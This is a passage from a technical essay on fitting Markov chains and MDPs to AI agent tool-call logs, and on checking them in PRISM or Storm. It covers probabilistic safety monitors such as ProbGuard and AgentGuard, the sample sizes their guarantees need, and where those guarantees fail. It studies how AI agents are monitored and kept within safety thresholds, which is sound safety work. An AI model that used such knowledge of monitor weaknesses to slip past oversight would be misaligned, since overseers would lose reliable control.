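The effect is strongest in states the agent rarely visits. Suppose the agent has left a state five times, always to the same safe state, and the only other valid move is a safety violation. The smoothed probability of that violation is $(0+1)/(5+2)$, or 1 in 7, although the logs contain no example of it. The predicted probability of staying safe is then at most 0.86, so a monitor with a safety threshold of 0.9 would intervene on every visit. This estimate also depends on how finely the developer has divided the safe states. With four safe next states instead of one, the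 same five departures would give a violation probability of 1 in 10.

Plain counts are no better here, since they give the violation a probability of zero. If all five observed departures from a state were safe, the violation rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Such a state needs more data, and until more are collected, a report should give the number of departures next to the probability.

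*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives this uncertainty as an interval for every transition. Laplace smoothing with $\alpha=1$ is equivalent to a Bayesian estimate that initially treats all possible probabilities as equally plausible, so the analyst can calculate a 95 per cent interval from a standard distribution. For the move from B to Success, the interval is about 0.16 to 0.25 with the 300 departures from B in the full log, and about 0.09 to 0.35 with the 30 in the small log.

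TraceToChain also computes bootstrap intervals by repeatedly drawing whole runs at random from the log, with replacement, refitting the chain each time and recording how much the estimates vary. The Bayesian interval assumes that each departure from a state is an independent draw, while the bootstrap keeps each run together and so allows for dependence within it. The two agreed to within about 0.01 at the median, but the traces were synthetic, generated from Markov chains in which departures are independent by construction. With logs from a real agent, a bootstrap interval much wider than the Bayesian one would be a warning that departures are not independent.

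### Incomplete runs

A run that uses up its budget is complete and counts as a failure. A run is incomplete if its outcome is missing from the log, perhaps because the server crashed, somebody stopped the agent, or the analyst exported the log while the agent was still working.

TraceToChain keeps the transitions that occurred before the log broke off and adds no outcome. Suppose that 20 incomplete runs join the 100 complete ones. Between them they add 30 transitions from A to A, 20 from A to B and 60 from B to B, and all of them break off in B. There are several ways to treat them:

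| Treatment of the 20 incomplete runs | Success from A |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| Leave them out | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| Keep their transitions in the chain | 0.61 |
| Count them as successes | 80/120 = 0.67 |

The chain's figure equals $(60+20\times\frac{2}{3})/120$, which counts each incomplete run as two thirds of a success because that is the estimated probability of success from B. This is reasonable if the logs broke off for reasons unrelated to the agent's progress, such as a power failure, but too optimistic if engineers tend to stop agents that keep repeating the same steps. When the reason is unknown, the first and last rows of the table bound the success rate of these 120 runs.

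Incomplete runs also affect how quickly the fitted chain finishes. With the extra 60 transitions from B to B, the chance of succeeding at the next call from B falls from 0.20 to 0.17, and the chance of failing falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Their ratio stays the same, so the probability of eventual success from B remains two thirds, but the chain takes longer to finish and is less likely to succeed within a fixed number of calls. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that the estimated probabilities of both success and failure may be too low when many runs are incomplete. In its own held-out experiments, only about 5 per cent of runs were incomplete.

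Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because patients drop out of trials. Their standard tool is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* (2021) describes it using the number of patients still under observation in a state just before a given time and the number who then move to another state. Applying it to an agent would mean estimating separate transition probabilities for the first call, the second call and so on, instead of pooling all calls.

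Estimating the probabilities separately for each call is useful when the Markov property is in doubt. According to *Non‐Markov Nonparametric Estimation of Complex Multistate Outcomes After Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* (2025), the estimator still gives the right probability of being in each state at each time even if the process is not Markov, provided that patients drop out at random. An analyst could therefore use it to find how many code-fixing runs have succeeded by the twentieth call. Without the Markov property, however, it is not reliable for the probability of moving on from a later state. Statisticians then use a landmark method, which restricts the estimate to the patients who were in that state at a chosen time and so leaves a smaller sample. In the example with the Edited and Passing states, the equivalent is to follow only the 80 runs that reached Passing, which gives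 0.81 instead of the chain's 0.92.

### How many runs one success rate needs

In the example, the chain's answer of 0.6 is the same as the raw success rate, so it has the same uncertainty, even though the chain is estimated from 550 transitions. With 60 successes in 100 independent runs, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.50 to 0.69.

To plan a log before knowing the result, an analyst can use a formula that holds for any success rate. To estimate one proportion by counting, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a confidence of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

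$$R\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent ($\delta=0.05$), this is $3.69/0.02$, or 185 runs after rounding up. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The formula covers the worst case, so the usual interval for a particular log is often narrower.

Safety questions often concern events that never occurred in the log. If $R$ independent runs contain no failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/R}$, or roughly $3/R$.

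| Independent runs | Error guaranteed by the formula | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 3.0% |
| 185 | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.030% |

To claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, a team needs 299 runs without a failure. For a rate below 0.1 per cent, it needs 2,995. Using a Markov chain reduces these numbers only if the team assumes that the agent behaves like the chain.

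All of them also assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same tasks are not independent evidence about new tasks. Suppose that half of all bugs are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance, so the average is 0.6. If a team picks ten bugs at random and runs the agent ten times on each, its estimate of that average from the 100 runs is only as precise as one from about 23 runs on 23 different bugs, because most of the uncertainty comes from which ten bugs it picked.

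*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that when attempts at a task share a hidden condition, such as the task's difficulty, the probability that all of them succeed is higher than independence would predict, and the probability that at least one succeeds is lower. With the easy and hard bugs, two attempts both succeed with probability 0.45 instead of $0.6^2=0.36$, and at least one succeeds with probability 0.75 instead of 0.84. Any team with repeated runs can check for this by comparing how often two attempts both succeed with the square of the single-attempt success rate. If the difference is large, the team should not treat the runs as independent samples from one chain.

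### The PAC bound in ProbGuard

A monitor has to give a probability from whatever state the agent is in, so an accurate figure for the start is not enough. For this, Wang and colleagues use an analysis by Bazille and colleagues (2020). They call a learned chain PAC-correct if

$$\Pr\left(\,\left|P_{\text{learned}}-P_{\text{true}}\right|\le\varepsilon\,\right)\ge1-\delta$$

where $P_{\text{learned}}$ and $P_{\text{true}}$ are the probabilities of satisfying a property, such as never reaching an unsafe state, in the learned chain and in the true one. The outer probability refers to the random choice of traces. In ProbGuard's algorithm the bound serves as a stopping rule. The algorithm adds one trace, updates the counts, recomputes the required number of departures from each state, and continues until every state has enough.

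The main difficulty is that a tiny error in a transition probability can produce a large error in the estimated failure rate. An agent that at each step succeeds with probability 0.0005, fails with probability 0.0005 and otherwise stays where it is will fail in half of its runs. If the failure probability estimated from the log is 0.00025 per step, and the success probability is estimated correctly, the fitted chain fails in only a third of its runs. An error of 0.00025 per step leads to an error of 0.17 in the failure rate because a typical run passes through the same state about a thousand times.

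The conditioning number, $B$, limits how much such errors can grow. For a given target, such as Success, call a state open if the chain may or may not reach the target from it. Let $\ell$ be the smallest number of steps within which the chain can leave the open states, whichever one it starts from, and let $c$ be the smallest probability of leaving within $\ell$ steps. The ratio $\ell/c$ limits the growth of errors for that target, and $B$ is the largest such ratio over all targets. In the code-fixing chain, the open states are A and B. The chain can leave them in one step, with probability 0.04 from A and 0.30 from B, so $\ell=1$, $c=0.04$ and $B=25$.

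If every transition probability is within $\varepsilon/B$ of the truth, then the answer is within $\varepsilon$. The analysis divides the permitted risk $\delta$ equally among the states, so that the risks of a bad estimate add up to no more than $\delta$. Leaving out a refinement that lowers the requirement when the transition probabilities are far from one half, each state $i$ needs

$$n_i\ge(1.1\,B)^2\,\frac{\ln(2\,|S|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

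departures, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Apart from the first factor and the division by states, this is the formula for a single proportion. The 1.1 makes room for smoothing. Bazille and colleagues choose the smoothing constant for each state so that it adds at most a tenth to the sampling error. ProbGuard's fixed constant of 1 stays within that limit only when the counts are large.

For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the team would need to observe about 192,000 departures from each of A and B in the four-state code-fixing chain. An average run leaves A 2.5 times, so that would take about 77,000 runs, whereas estimating only the success rate from the start would take 185. The larger number of runs would give the team a guarantee for both states and for every property the theorem covers.

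Rarely visited states can raise the number of runs much further, because the requirement applies to each state separately. Even with the most favourable conditioning number, $B=1$, a four-state chain needs 308 departures from every state. If only one run in fifty enters a particular state, and each of those runs leaves it once, the team needs over 15,000 runs to collect 308 departures from it.

Wang and colleagues calculated the requirements for their own two domains at the same error and confidence:

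| Domain | Estimate | Conditioning number with smoothing | Traces required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household agents | Smoothed counts | 1.0 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 |
| Driving | Plain counts | 10 million to 100 million | 185 to 1,016 |

The upper figure for household agents looks too low. With $B=481$, the formula requires more than 12 million departures from each state, even with the largest reduction the refinement allows. To reach that total with 100,000 traces, each trace would have to leave every state more than 120 times on average, which is implausible for short tasks such as picking up an object and putting it in a cupboard.

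The smoothed bound can't be met in the driving domain, because the moves between abstract states have probabilities below 0.00001 and errors can grow enormously. Wang and colleagues therefore don't smooth the estimates there and use a different theorem from the same analysis, which needs far fewer traces. The lower end of its range is 185 traces, exactly the number that the formula for one proportion gives.

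The two numbers coincide because the theorem covers only the probability of reaching a failure from the initial state before returning to that state. A chain fitted to plain counts gives the same estimate of this probability as counting the traces that failed, by the kind of equality proved above. Learning the whole chain with this guarantee therefore takes no more traces than estimating one proportion. A monitor in the middle of a drive needs the probability of staying safe from the car's current state, and 185 traces do not guarantee an estimate of that to within 0.1. Plain counts also bring back the problem of unseen moves, because if no trace in the log contains a collision, the learned chain gives collisions a probability of zero.

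Wang and colleagues used 30 traces for each driving scenario and 30 for each household task. They say they kept the number deliberately small, well below what the bounds require, and report that the monitor was still useful in practice. By the formula for one proportion, 30 traces guarantee only that the error is at most about 0.25, even for the probability from the start state. A monitor with a safety threshold of 0.9 needs to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 15 per cent risk, but 30 safe traces cannot rule out a risk of 9.5 per cent.

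The household traces may contain less information than the same number of independent runs would. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, which makes the model choose its most likely output almost every time, so thirty attempts at the same task may be nearly identical. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists this setting among the conditions under which repeated runs may not be independent.

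The PAC bound also assumes that the abstracted system is itself a Markov chain. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the "true" probability is that of an unknown chain over the same abstract states as the learned one. If the next abstract state also depends on how the agent reached the current one, no such chain exists, and the bound does not cover the difference between the computed probability and the agent's real behaviour. In the example with the Edited and Passing states, a million runs in the same proportions would still give a success probability of 0.92 from Passing, with a very narrow interval, although only 81 per cent of the runs that reached Passing succeeded. Estimating the success rate from the start does not require this assumption, only independent runs on the same mix of tasks that the agent will face in use.

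## Asking the questions in PRISM or Storm

An analyst can type the counts from the code-fixing agent's log straight into a PRISM model:

```
dtmc

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 = A, 1 = B, 2 = Success, 3 = Failure

  [] s=0  -> 150/250:(s'=0) + 90/250:(s'=1) + 10/250:(s'=3);
  [] s=1  -> 210/300:(s'=1) + 60/300:(s'=2) + 30/300:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "edited"  = s=1;
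label "success" = s=2;
label "failure" = s=3;
label "done"    = s>=2;

rewards "calls"
  s<=1 : 1;
endrewards
```

The keyword `dtmc` declares a Markov chain. Each line with an arrow is a command. The condition on the left selects a state, and the right side lists the possible next values of `s` with their probabilities. Writing `true` on the right side leaves `s` unchanged, so Success and Failure are absorbing. Labels name sets of states for use in queries, and the `rewards` block adds 1 for every call the agent makes from A or B. PRISM checks that the probabilities in each command add up to 1, which catches most copying mistakes. For a larger chain, it can import the transition matrix from a text file.

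Storm also accepts models written in the PRISM language. In AgentGuard, Koohestani converts the learned model into a PRISM program and passes it to Storm through a Python interface.

Four queries cover most of what an analyst wants to know about this agent:

| Query | Meaning | Answer from A |
|---|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "success" ]` | Eventual success | 0.6 |
| `P=? [ F<=5 "success" ]` | Success within 5 calls | 0.337 |
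| `P=? [ !"edited" U "failure" ]` | Failure before the first edit | 0.1 |
| `R{"calls"}=? [ F "done" ]` | Expected number of calls | 5.5 |

PRISM computes an answer for every state but reports only the one for the initial state. The analyst writes `filter(state, P=? [ F "success" ], s=1)` to get the probability of success from B, which is 0.667. When Wang and colleagues ran PRISM at every decision, it took about 430 milliseconds each time, so ProbGuard computes the answers for all states once and looks them up during the run.

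### Success, with and without a step limit

For eventual success, the checker first examines which states can reach which others. As Kwiatkowska and Parker explain, this finds every state whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, here Failure and Success, without any rounding. Each remaining state $s$ gets one equation:

$$x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

For A and B, these are the two equations already solved by hand. Model checkers often solve larger systems by iteration. The simplest version sets every unknown to 0, computes the right-hand sides, puts the results back in, and repeats. After $k$ rounds, the value for a state is the probability of success within $k$ steps, so the same calculation answers the query with a limit:

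| Calls allowed | From B | From A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.257 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.543 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.598 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 0.600 |

Each figure for A is 0.6 times the previous figure for A plus 0.36 times the previous figure for B. For five calls, that is 0.6 × 0.257 + 0.36 × 0.507 = 0.337.

Without a limit, the checker needs a rule for when to stop. By default, PRISM stops when no value changes by more than one part in a million between rounds, but a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose an agent alternates between searching and editing, and each call ends the run in success with probability 0.0005 and in failure with probability 0.0005. The true probability of success is 0.5, but simple iteration stops after about 6,900 rounds at 0.4995, an error 500 times the size of the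 threshold. The option `-exact` avoids this error on small models by calculating with fractions, and interval iteration limits it on larger ones by approaching the answer from above and below. An error of 0.0005 is negligible next to the sampling error of a log with 100 runs, but the error grows as the chain takes more steps to finish.

Analysts can also misread the step limit. Raising it from 5 to 20 gives the agent more time but not a larger budget. All 40 failures in this log came from runs that used up their budget, and the chain keeps failing at the same rate however high the limit is. To ask about a larger budget, the analyst has to remove those 40 failures from the counts and use the step limit as the budget. The chain then gives a success probability of 0.63 for seven calls and 0.98 for twenty. The second figure depends on assuming that an agent still working after seven calls is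 as likely to succeed as one that has just started editing.

### The order of events

The operator `U` means "until", so `!"edited" U "failure"` is true of a run that reaches Failure without going through B first. A run that reaches B has already edited something, so the checker sets the value of B to 0 and solves $x_A=0.6\,x_A+0.04$. The answer is 0.1, which matches the 10 runs out of 100 that failed from A.

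Many rules for agents have this form. Dantas and colleagues give the example that an agent should access data without prior authentication with probability below 0.01. With suitable labels, and one tool call per step, this becomes:

`P<0.01 [ !"authenticated" U "data_access" ]`

An analyst who prefers to describe the permitted behaviour needs the weak-until operator `W`, as in `P>0.99 [ !"data_access" W "authenticated" ]`. `W` accepts a run in which the agent neither logs in nor accesses data. Under `U`, that harmless run would count as a breach, because `U` requires the agent to log in eventually.

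### Expected number of calls

Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the expected numbers of further calls. Every call costs 1, and the agent then continues from wherever the call has taken it:

$$e_B=1+0.7\,e_B=\frac{10}{3},\qquad e_A=1+0.6\,e_A+0.36\,e_B=5.5$$

The target of this query has to include failure as well as success. If the analyst writes `F "success"` instead of `F "done"`, PRISM returns infinity for any agent that sometimes fails, because it defines the expected reward as infinite whenever the run might never reach the target. In AgentGuard, Koohestani treats a very high expected number of cycles as a sign that the agent is looping. But if the target is a successful fix, this number is infinite even for an agent that sometimes fails without looping.

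To find the average length of successful runs, the analyst changes the reward in each state to the probability of success from that state, which is 0.6 in A and two thirds in B. The expected total reward is then 3.5, and dividing it by the overall success probability of 0.6 gives 5.8 calls. A team that logs the tokens used in each state can use those counts as rewards to compute the expected number of tokens per run.

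### Rules with deadlines

A step limit is enough for a single deadline. The query `P=? [ F<=100 "moving" ]`, evaluated when a traffic light turns green, gives the probability that a car moves within 100 control cycles, or ten seconds. But the traffic rule in ProbGuard applies to every green light on the drive. A car that meets each of ten independent deadlines with probability 0.99 meets all ten with probability of about 0.90. To compute the probability for the whole drive, the checker must track whether a deadline is running and how much time is left.

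Wang and colleagues supply this with their countdown automaton, which moves as follows:

| Present state | What the next cycle shows | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Light green, way clear, car standing | Wait 100 |
| Wait, any number | Car moving | Idle |
| Wait $i$, with $i$ above 0 | Car still standing | Wait $i-1$ |
| Wait 0 | Car still standing | Violation |

In all other cases the automaton stays where it is, and it never leaves Violation. ProbGuard runs it in step with the learned chain. A state of the combined chain is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the car's abstract state and $q$ is the state of the automaton. If $\delta(q,s')$ is the automaton's next state when the car enters $s'$, then

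$$P'\big((s,q),(s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}P(s,s') & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,s')\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Missing a deadline now means reaching the state labelled "violation", so `P=? [ G !"violation" ]` gives the probability of never missing a deadline.

Suppose a standing car has a 0.03 chance of moving off in each cycle, and only one light remains on its route. When the light turns green, the car has 100 cycles left and will meet the deadline with probability $1-0.97^{100}$, or 0.95. After 60 cycles of standing still, its abstract state is the same, but only 40 cycles are left and the probability has fallen to 0.70. A monitor with a safety threshold of 0.9 would intervene after 25 cycles.

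The automaton allows one more cycle than the written rule. It counts from 100 down to 0 during the first 100 cycles and reports a violation only at the 101st. For this rule, the extra cycle adds a tenth of a second. Another rule that Wang and colleagues use gives a car two cycles to stop at a red light, and there the extra cycle lengthens the deadline by half. Starting each count one lower would correct both.

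The rule itself has a gap too. Once the countdown is running, only movement stops it. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car, or the light turns red again, a driver who rightly keeps waiting still breaks the rule when the count runs out. PRISM would correctly compute the probability of breaking the rule as written, so somebody has to check the formula against the cases it is meant to cover.

### "Never unsafe" and the probability of staying safe

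Wang and colleagues state their safety rules in CTL, an older logic without probabilities, in the form AG ¬unsafe, which means that no path ever reaches an unsafe state. PRISM accepts this as `A [ G !"unsafe" ]` and returns true or false. ProbGuard's monitor instead uses the query `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`, which gives the probability that a path stays safe. In the household example, this probability was 0.86 and the CTL rule is false.

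The yes-or-no answer is of little use on a chain learned from logs. With plain counts, it is true exactly when no logged run was unsafe, which the analyst can check by searching the log. After Laplace smoothing, it is false whenever the developer's list of valid moves contains any route to an unsafe state, even if a million logged runs were safe. A false answer does come with an example path, which can help the developer find a move that should not have been on the list.

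Some paths are possible but have probability zero. The code-fixing agent could stay in A forever, so `A [ F "done" ]` is false, but `P>=1 [ F "done" ]` is true because the probability of staying in A for $n$ calls approaches zero as $n$ grows. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that the probability-1 statement is weaker. For "never unsafe", the two kinds of statement are equivalent on a finite chain, because any path to an unsafe state has finitely many steps and therefore positive probability.

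The operator `G` ("always") has no time limit unless the query sets one. If an agent runs indefinitely and has a 0.001 chance of an unsafe event at each step, it stays safe for 100 steps with probability 0.90, for 1,000 steps with probability 0.37, and forever with probability 0. The model therefore needs an absorbing state for the end of the task, or the query needs a step limit, as in `P=? [ G<=100 !"unsafe" ]`.

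### Leaving the choice of tool open

Each probability in the chain mixes the agent's choice of tool with the result of using it. An MDP keeps only the results and leaves the choice open. To build one for the code-fixing agent, suppose that it has two tools in B. "Test" runs the tests and commits the patch if they pass, and "edit" changes the code. The 300 calls from B divide as follows:

| Tool | Calls | To Success | Back to B | To Failure |
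|---|---|---|---|---|
| test | 150 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| edit | 150 | 0 | 120 | 30 |

In the PRISM model, `mdp` replaces `dtmc`, and two commands replace the one for B:

```
  [test] s=1 -> 60/150:(s'=2) + 90/150:(s'=1);
  [edit] s=1 -> 120/150:(s'=1) + 30/150:(s'=3);
```

The query `P=?` has no single answer now, because the probability depends on the policy. The analyst asks for `Pmin=?` or `Pmax=?`, the lowest or highest probability over all policies. For the maximum, the equation for B becomes

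$$x_B=\max\big(0.4+0.6\,x_B,\;\;0.8\,x_B\big)$$

and for the minimum, min replaces max. An agent that always tests succeeds from B with probability 1, and one that always edits never succeeds. From A, where one run in ten fails before reaching B, the results are:

| | Logged agent | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

Forgetting to change the first word of the file from `dtmc` can produce a wrong answer. PRISM displays a warning and then picks each of the two tools half the time. Here that gives the right answer, 0.6, but only because the logged agent used the tools equally often. If an agent tested on three calls out of four, it would succeed with probability 0.77, but PRISM would still return 0.6.

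Koohestani's description of AgentGuard blurs the same distinction. AgentGuard learns an MDP. As an example of what such a model can show, Koohestani says that after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the codebase 75 per cent of the time and looks for similar API calls 25 per cent of the time. Those percentages describe the agent's policy, which an MDP leaves out. `Pmin` and `Pmax` would be the same if the percentages were reversed. To use the percentages, the analyst has to put them back into the model, which turns the MDP into a chain.

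Building the chain requires no new data. In TriCEGAR, Koohestani and colleagues count every combination of state, tool and next state, and adding these up over the tools gives the counts for the chain. The chain is the right model for predicting how the current agent will do, while the MDP is useful for estimating how much better or worse the agent could do if it chose tools differently.

### Reading the minimum and the maximum

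The maximum and minimum probabilities are most useful when somebody knows the environment and has written the MDP by hand. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses them as the reference for policies that language models write, since no policy can do better than the maximum. To score a policy, the tool COOL-MC starts in the initial state, gets the policy's action in each state the policy can reach, and adds only the states that action can lead to. The result is an ordinary Markov chain with one probability of success, which the analyst can compare with the maximum.

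With an MDP learned from logs, the policy behind an extreme may make no sense. PRISM can export the policy that attains a maximum, and in the example it tests in B every time. After a failed test it runs the same tests on the same code, with another 0.4 chance that they pass. The figure of 0.4 came from a log in which the agent had usually changed the code in between. A predicate for "the code has changed since the last test" would separate the two situations. If the logged agent never retested unchanged code, and editing was equally risky in both situations, the equations become

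$$x_{\text{changed}}=0.4+0.6\,x_{\text{unchanged}},\qquad x_{\text{unchanged}}=0.8\,x_{\text{changed}}$$

and the maximum from A falls from 0.9 to 0.69. The logged agent's 0.6 does not move. So the extremes can depend on the choice of predicates far more than the chain's overall success rate does.

A cautious team would look at the minimum probability of success and the maximum probability of failure. TriCEGAR's prototype reports the opposite pair, the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. Koohestani and colleagues describe such bounds as conservative risk indicators and suggest warning the user when the minimum failure probability exceeds a threshold. These are best-case figures, so I don't see how they can be called conservative. In the example the minimum failure probability is 0.1, so a warning set at 0.2 would not be triggered by an agent that fails in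 40 per cent of its runs. A high minimum is still informative, because the run is then likely to fail whichever tools the agent chooses, and the team may as well stop it.

On an MDP, the direction of the inequality in a yes-or-no query determines whether the checker uses the minimum or maximum probability over all policies. `P>=0.5 [ F "success" ]` is true only if every policy succeeds with probability at least 0.5, so the checker compares the minimum with 0.5. For `P<0.5 [ F "success" ]`, it checks that the maximum is below 0.5. Both statements are false in the example.

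One harmless tool can make the cautious figures worthless. Suppose the agent in B can only test or search, and searching always leads back to B. Any agent that keeps testing now and then will succeed from B with probability 1. But the minimum probability of success is 0, because one policy searches forever. That policy also never fails, so the minimum probability of failure from B is 0 too. Nearly every agent has some tool that reads without changing anything, so nearly every learned MDP has such a loop.

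AgentGuard's query `Pmax=? [ G !"write_fix" ]` has this problem. Koohestani uses it to compute the probability that the agent never writes a fix, but the result is 1 whenever the model contains a closed loop of other tools that the agent can be sure of reaching, regardless of what the agent usually does.

PRISM's option `-fair` excludes policies that keep returning to a state and forever ignore one of the choices there. When test and search are the only tools, this raises the minimum from B to 1. But it assumes that the agent won't get stuck repeating the same choices, and Koohestani and colleagues list repeating steps without progress among the failures they want to detect. Adding the budget to the model is safer, because an agent that keeps searching then reaches Failure when the budget runs out, instead of counting as one that never fails. The minimum probability of success remains 0.

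### A range for uncertain probabilities

PRISM also uses `Pmin` and `Pmax` for a different kind of range. An interval Markov chain has no choice of tools, but each transition has a lower and an upper limit instead of one probability, which suits figures estimated from a log. Storm supports interval models too, as Volk and colleagues show for MDPs. With the 95 per cent intervals from the full log of 100 runs, rounded to two decimals, the commands for A and B become:

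```
  [] s=0 -> [0.54,0.66]:(s'=0) + [0.30,0.42]:(s'=1) + [0.02,0.07]:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 -> [0.64,0.75]:(s'=1) + [0.16,0.25]:(s'=2) + [0.07,0.14]:(s'=3);
```

The probability of success from A then lies between 0.43 and 0.75. This range is wider than the interval of 0.50 to 0.69 for the raw success rate because its lower bound is calculated with every transition probability at its least favourable value at once. More runs would narrow this range, but not the MDP's range of 0 to 0.9, which comes from leaving the agent's policy unspecified.

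## Testing whether a memoryless model fits the logs

A chain fitted to plain counts always reproduces the success rate in the logs, so matching that rate doesn't test the model. A useful test compares the chain with the logs on something that fitting doesn't force to match, such as what the agent does after two particular states in a row, how long its successful runs take, or how often it succeeds from a state in the middle of a run.

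### Comparing one step of memory with two

The chains so far are first-order, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. In a second-order chain, they also depend on the previous state. If the agent has the Markov property, including the previous state makes no difference beyond chance.

In the four-state code-fixing chain, the only place to look is B, because an agent in A can only have come from A. Suppose the 300 departures from B divide as follows, according to where the agent was one call earlier:

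| Entered B from | Next: B | Next: Success | Next: Failure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (it has just made its first edit) | 84 | 0 | 6 | 90 |
| B | 126 | 60 | 24 | 210 |
| Both | 210 | 60 | 30 | 300 |

The first row has no successes because the agent still has to run the tests. The fitted chain does not distinguish between the rows, so its expected count for the first row is 18 successes.

The likelihood of a model is the probability it gives to the observed log. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two chains is

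$$G^2=2\sum O\,\ln\frac{O}{E}$$

where $O$ is the count in a cell and $E$ is the count expected if the two rows had the same probabilities. Here $G^2$ is 53.8. The second-order chain has two more free probabilities than the first-order chain, so if the earlier state were irrelevant, $G^2$ would average about 2 and exceed 6.0 in only 5 per cent of logs.

The number of free probabilities matters because a model with longer memory always fits the data it was learned from better. In *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns*, Singer, Helic and colleagues (2014) generated random clicks with no memory, and the likelihood still rose with each step of memory they added to the model.

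The Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrects for this by charging 2 points for each free probability. With $k_1$ and $k_2$ free probabilities in the two chains,

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}}=2(k_2-k_1)-G^2$$

TraceToChain keeps the first-order chain if this difference is positive. In the example, it is 4 − 53.8 = −49.8, so TraceToChain would reject the chain.

The rejected chain gives a 0.34 probability that a visit to B leads to success within two calls, but the proportion in the logs is 0.40. Each of the 60 successful runs was in B both one call and two calls before it succeeded, so 120 of the 300 visits to B led to success within two calls. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses a general version of this check, squaring the matrix of one-step probabilities and comparing the result with the observed two-step probabilities. Its states are hidden regimes inferred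 from reasoning models, not states from tool logs. Its chains predict better than a baseline of shuffled sequences, which shows that the present state matters but doesn't rule out an effect of earlier states.

An analyst can also divide the rows of the table of departures into early and late calls, or by task, instead of by previous state. A large $G^2$ then shows that the probabilities change during a run or between tasks.

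### AutoTool's measurements

The clearest published figures on this question come from a project about saving computation. Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, wanted to skip some calls to the language model by guessing the next tool from the previous ones. They recorded 322 runs, with 6,014 tool calls, of an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science experiments. They measured the uncertainty about the next tool as entropy:

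| Known about the past | Uncertainty about the next tool | $G^2$ for the added step | Additional free probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50 bits | | |
| Last tool | 2.52 bits | 9,391 | 361 |
| Last two tools | 1.93 bits | 5,437 | 3,914 |

Both steps were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001, but only the second, the drop from 2.52 to 1.93 bits, is relevant to the Markov property. The first shows only that the present state helps to predict the next one, which is consistent with a Markov chain. For example, the agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7 per cent of the time.

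That drop is exaggerated. The 361 additional probabilities in the first step are 19 squared, which corresponds to 20 tools and therefore 8,000 possible triples of tools. The log contains only about 5,400 triples. If a pair of tools occurs once, the fitted model gives probability 1 to whatever came next, so the uncertainty after that pair appears to be zero. Fitted uncertainty therefore falls even when the earlier tool is irrelevant. With $d$ additional probabilities and $N$ calls, it falls on average by roughly

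$$\frac{d}{2N\ln 2}=\frac{3914}{2\times6014\times0.693}\approx0.47\text{ bits}$$

So chance could account for most of the 0.59-bit drop but, by the same calculation, for only 0.04 bits of the 0.98-bit drop in the first step.

The significance test accounts for the number of probabilities, and 5,437 is still far above 3,914. But the AIC difference is 2 × 3,914 − 5,437, or +2,391, which favours the first-order chain. By TraceToChain's rule, a chain of tool names would pass the order test on these logs even though Jia and Li's test rejects it. The results differ because the significance test checks whether the earlier tool has any effect at all, while AIC estimates whether a table with 3,914 more probabilities would predict new calls better. The earlier tool probably has some effect, but the log is too small to estimate it by counting triples. AutoTool uses the last two tools. Jia and Li report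 that using only one made predictions less accurate, and that using three or more matched far fewer past runs.

Both criteria rely on approximations meant for large counts, which can be badly wrong when counts are small. In *Exact test for Markov order*, Pethel and Hahs (2013) simulated four-state chains and applied the usual chi-squared test, which should reject a correct model 5 per cent of the time. With 400 observations, it rejected the correct model for a first-order chain 9 per cent of the time. For fourth-order chains, which require counting 4,096 combinations of states, it rejected the correct model 74 per cent of the time.

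They solve this by rearranging the sequence at random while keeping every transition count and the first and last states the same. A sequence of twelve zeros and ones in their paper has 80 such rearrangements. Under a first-order chain, all of them are equally likely, so the analyst computes $G^2$ for each, or for a large random sample of them, and counts how often the value is at least as large as the real sequence's. This kept false rejections at about 5 per cent in both cases above. For an agent's log, the analyst can join the runs end to end with a marker between them and rearrange the result.

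AutoTool's result is also about tool names, not richer states. After a code-fixing agent runs the tests, its next move depends heavily on whether they passed. A chain of tool names omits the test result, so earlier tools may help predict the next move by giving indirect evidence of that result. If the chain's states included the predicate "the tests passed", the earlier tools might add nothing.

Singer and colleagues tested 1.8 million paths from a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another. The tests favoured at most one step of memory when the states were 360,417 articles, but longer memory when the states were 25 topics. There were too few clicks per article to detect longer memory at the article level, and a topic also leaves out which article the player is reading. The result of such a test therefore depends on the chosen states as well as on the agent.

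### Predicting held-out runs

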